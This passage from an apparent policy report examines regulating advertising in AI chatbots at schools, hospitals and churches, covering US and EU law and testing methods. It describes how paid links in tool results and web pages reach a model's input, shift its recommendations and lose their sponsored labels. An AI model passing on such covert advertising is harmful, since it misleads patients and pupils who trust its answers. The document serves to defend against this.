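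The bill's definition of an advertisement leaves two gaps. It covers only goods, services and brands, so the lay movement could still pay to promote its reading of the passages on divorce. It also requires an exchange of value between the brand and the chatbot's provider. If a brace maker pays the owner of a website that the hospital's assistant uses as a source, the hospital receives nothing and the definition may not apply.

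The model bill is not yet law. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*, Representative Foushee has introduced a version in Congress as H.R. 9619, and legislators have introduced it in seven states.

Senate bill S.4407 is narrower. The U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, would forbid chatbot companies to use the personal data of users they know to be under 18 for targeted advertising. As introduced in April, it would do surprisingly little for the boy with the equations:

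- It excludes educational products from its definition of a chatbot, so his school's tutor would probably fall outside it.
- If he used a general chatbot, the company could still show him an advertisement in response to his most recent prompt.
- It defines a user as someone with an account or profile, so it might not protect him if he used the chatbot without signing in.

A second Senate bill, S.4199, goes further by including a ban on advertising to minors through chatbots, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC supports the bill but regrets that the committee removed people's right to sue under it. On 5 August 2026 the committee approved amended versions of both bills by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*), and they then went to the full Senate. The House has already passed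 a rival package, which several senators have called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Vermont considered checking educational technology before pupils use it. The House version of the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to educational technology products* (2026) would have had education officials recommend by November 2027 how to certify such products. The officials would have had to consider, among other things, whether a product used AI or carried targeted advertising.

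The Senate dropped certification and proposed a two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools, but the moratorium was also dropped, according to *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, the law firm DRM's account of the session. Only a registry remained, which the governor signed into law as part of Act 138 on 16 June 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Act (Vermont Legislature, 2026) requires suppliers to list their products, link to their terms and attest that they meet privacy and child-safety standards, but it doesn't require anyone to certify the products. The House also wanted suppliers to identify the products they offered schools for free, which would have helped parents find those most likely to depend on advertising, but the final Act omits this requirement. The Act also excludes products that schools use without the supplier's knowledge, as may happen when a teacher tells a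 class to use a consumer chatbot.

Student data laws restrict the use of personal information, and California's AB 1159 will extend such protections to university students in July 2027. A school or university could obey these laws and still show everyone the same advertisement, since doing so requires no personal information.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not intend this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

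The ban might apply to an assistant that pushed ruinous loans on people who couldn't pay their rent, but it would rarely apply to an honest advertisement. The boy is young, but a subscription to a decent tutoring service is unlikely to do him significant harm. Bereavement isn't a listed vulnerability, so the man looking for a psalm may not be covered. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are also not harmful manipulation in themselves.

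### Deception and drug promotion

Regulators can act against hidden advertising without a new AI law. In the United States, the FTC can treat an undisclosed sponsored recommendation as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. A hospital's AI supplier that secretly took money to recommend a particular brace would be an obvious target.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it must show a substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The pupil can't avoid the advertisement in his homework, but a few seconds of annoyance would hardly count as a substantial injury. The FTC's powers cover mainly businesses, which excludes most public schools, churches and non-profit hospitals. It can still pursue the companies that supply these institutions with AI assistants, and state attorneys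 general often have broader powers.

Drug promotion has stricter rules. A drug company's advertisement in the US must give a fair balance of benefits and risks and be consistent with the drug's approved uses. If the company pays for a recommendation in a hospital assistant's answer, the FDA could reasonably treat the answer as the company's promotion. The company would then have trouble complying, because it has to send the FDA promotional material at the time of first use, and a language model writes something new each time. The payment might also break the Anti-Kickback Statute if Medicare paid for the drug.

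A labelled card with fixed wording fits these rules much more easily, so they would discourage sponsored drug recommendations but not the heart patient's honest card. The FTC would be the main regulator of advertising for the knee brace.

The EU's consumer law protects children more directly by banning advertisements that urge them to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, even if the advertisement is accurate. A card that told the boy to ask his mother for a subscription would break this rule, but one that only described the tutoring service might not.

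### Free speech and religious freedom

An American state that wanted to ban honest advertisements from private hospitals' assistants would face a constitutional challenge. The main test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court considered New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. A court asks:

1. Does the advertising concern something lawful, and is it free of deception? If not, the First Amendment doesn't protect it.
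2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

The Court accepted that New York had a substantial interest in saving energy and that the ban advanced it. But the ban failed the fourth requirement because it also stopped companies from promoting devices that would save energy. Later cases relaxed that requirement somewhat, so that a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose is enough.

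A ban covering the heart patient's card would pass the first two steps fairly easily, since the card is honest and states have a strong interest in patients' trust in medical advice. The third step is harder because the experiments show that advertisements can change the answers of models that read them, while this card appears below the answer and doesn't influence it in that way. At the fourth step, the hospital would argue that a label is enough. The state could cite the book experiment, in which labels had little clear effect, but a judge might want evidence from patients.

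*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) weakens the state's position further. Pharmacies were selling records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies' sales representatives used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred selling these records for marketing, or using them in marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck down the law six to three. It objected that Vermont let researchers and others use the information but denied it to drug companies for promotion, and it said a state could not suppress truthful marketing just because it was persuasive.

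The decision makes it harder to defend laws that would let a chatbot company use conversations for most purposes but not for advertising. The best reply is that a patient's confidences are very different from a doctor's prescribing record. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law, allowing disclosure in only a few circumstances, would have been easier to defend. Winters and colleagues drafted their bill with constitutional challenges in mind, and it also limits the use of chats for training and forbids companies to sell them. Those limits should help it in court, although no court has ruled on it yet.

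Disclosure rules are the easiest to defend in court, because courts are usually more lenient when the government requires a company to state plain facts about its own product. But they also do the least for pupils who have to use the product.

A state has much more freedom when it chooses software for its own schools and hospitals. It can refuse to buy an AI tutor that carries advertising, just as Shaker Heights could refuse political placards. The tutoring company remains free to advertise elsewhere. For public schools, a purchasing rule is therefore stronger and less risky than a general law.

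Churches are at the other extreme, because a state can't decide what may appear beside a prayer and American courts don't settle questions of doctrine. If the lay movement paid for an answer about divorce, a judge could ask whether the app had hidden the payment, but not whether the answer was faithful to the church's teaching. General laws against fraud and deception still apply to religious bodies, and consumer law still applies to a start-up that sells prayers.

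Religious bodies will therefore have to make most of the rules themselves. A diocese could forbid paid placement in every assistant its parishes provide, and keep supporters' names on a separate page. Catholic canon law already requires a bishop's permission to publish prayer books, and a bishop could apply similar standards before endorsing an app. He has no power over an app whose developer doesn't want his endorsement, but he can tell parishioners that he hasn't endorsed it. In a tradition without bishops, each congregation would have to decide for itself.

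### Keeping advertisements away from the model

These rules are of little use if an institution can't control what its assistant reads. If the institution permits advertising cards, the safest design is the one OpenAI describes for ChatGPT, in which a separate system adds the card without showing it to the model. The card should also stay out of the model's input in later turns, or the model might begin to repeat the advertiser's claims.

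Separating the cards doesn't deal with advertisements that come through outside tools. If the hospital's assistant uses a tool to find shops that stock knee braces, the tool's owner may earn a commission from some of those shops, and the model then receives the paid links along with the ordinary results.

In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that provide tools to AI models through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Only 579, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements during the tests. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't test servers that require a login and tried only some of the tools on the others. Still, an institution that picks its tools carefully should be able to avoid most advertising.

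The advertisements that did appear were hard to recognise. Only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Ordinary ad-blocking software would not have helped much, since a widely used list of advertising addresses matched just 4.5% of the links. In more than half of the cases where the researchers looked for the source, they attributed the advertisement to the tool's own operator, often through an affiliate link that earns a commission. A hospital therefore can't protect itself just by blocking the big advertising networks.

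Many of the advertisements also changed when the question expressed an intention to buy, whereas repeating the same question produced nearly identical ones. A hospital that tested the tool only with "How does a knee brace work?" could miss the advertisements patients see when they ask where to buy a brace.

A hospital can limit the risk by approving each tool and source in advance, and by removing advertisements from web pages before the model reads them. It should also keep a record of what the model receives, so that someone can trace a suspicious recommendation. The hospital has to repeat the approval from time to time, because a tool's owner can add advertising later.

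When an AI model answers a patient, it may leave out the label on a properly labelled advertisement. *Ads for Agents* proposes attaching a standard note to every paid item, giving the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason the item was selected and the destination of the link. The hospital's app could then display the note directly, whatever the model wrote. This depends on the tool's owner being honest, but auditors could check the notes against the commission codes in the links.

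### A paired test

The hospital can run its own paired test to check whether the separation works. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as essentially what such a test measures, the probability that the system chooses a product when the intervention is present minus the probability when it is absent.

Before starting, the hospital should choose the product and decide what counts as recommending it. It also has to decide how many answers to collect. Researchers commonly use a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if the advertisement does nothing. They also aim for 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If *p*₁ is the share of answers that recommend the product without the advertisement and *p*₂ is the share with it, the number of independent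 answers needed in each arm of the test is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. For a rise from 35% to 47.6%, the size of the effect in the Mount Sinai study, the part in square brackets is 0.477 and the squared difference is 0.0159, so the hospital would need about 236 answers with the advertisement and 236 without it. Detecting a rise from 35% to only 40% would require about 1,470 answers in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

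These figures assume that every answer is independent. If the hospital asks about the same heart patient 236 times, it learns a lot about his case but very little about anyone else's. The effect of advertisements can vary widely between cases, as it did in the Mount Sinai study.

If the average effect is 12.6 percentage points but varies between cases with a standard deviation of 25 points, the hospital would need at least 31 different cases, however many times it repeated each one. With ten answers per case in each arm, about 55 cases would be enough, making 550 answers per arm instead of 236. If the average effect were five points with the same variation, the hospital would need at least 196 cases. Writing more cases is therefore usually a better use of a doctor's time than repeating the old ones.

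A test that finds no difference can still miss a moderate effect. If the assistant recommended the drug in 35% of 236 independent answers in each arm, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly nine percentage points, so the hospital could rule out only a very large effect. If it tested 20 products separately, it should also expect about one false alarm even if none of the advertisements had any effect.

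A school has an easier task, because its tutor should never promote a sponsor. If the tutor gives 300 independent answers without a promotion, the school can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% for questions of that kind. The test should include students' wrong answers and requests for extra help, since a tutoring company would pay to advertise at those moments. A parish could run the same test with questions about funerals and prayer, but counting brand names wouldn't reveal a sponsored reading of scripture, so someone who knows the church's teaching would have to compare the answers with it.

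The test also requires a version of the system without the advertising for comparison. A sponsor's line is easy to remove from the system prompt, but marketing that the model learned during training is not. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model, the system prompt or the tools.
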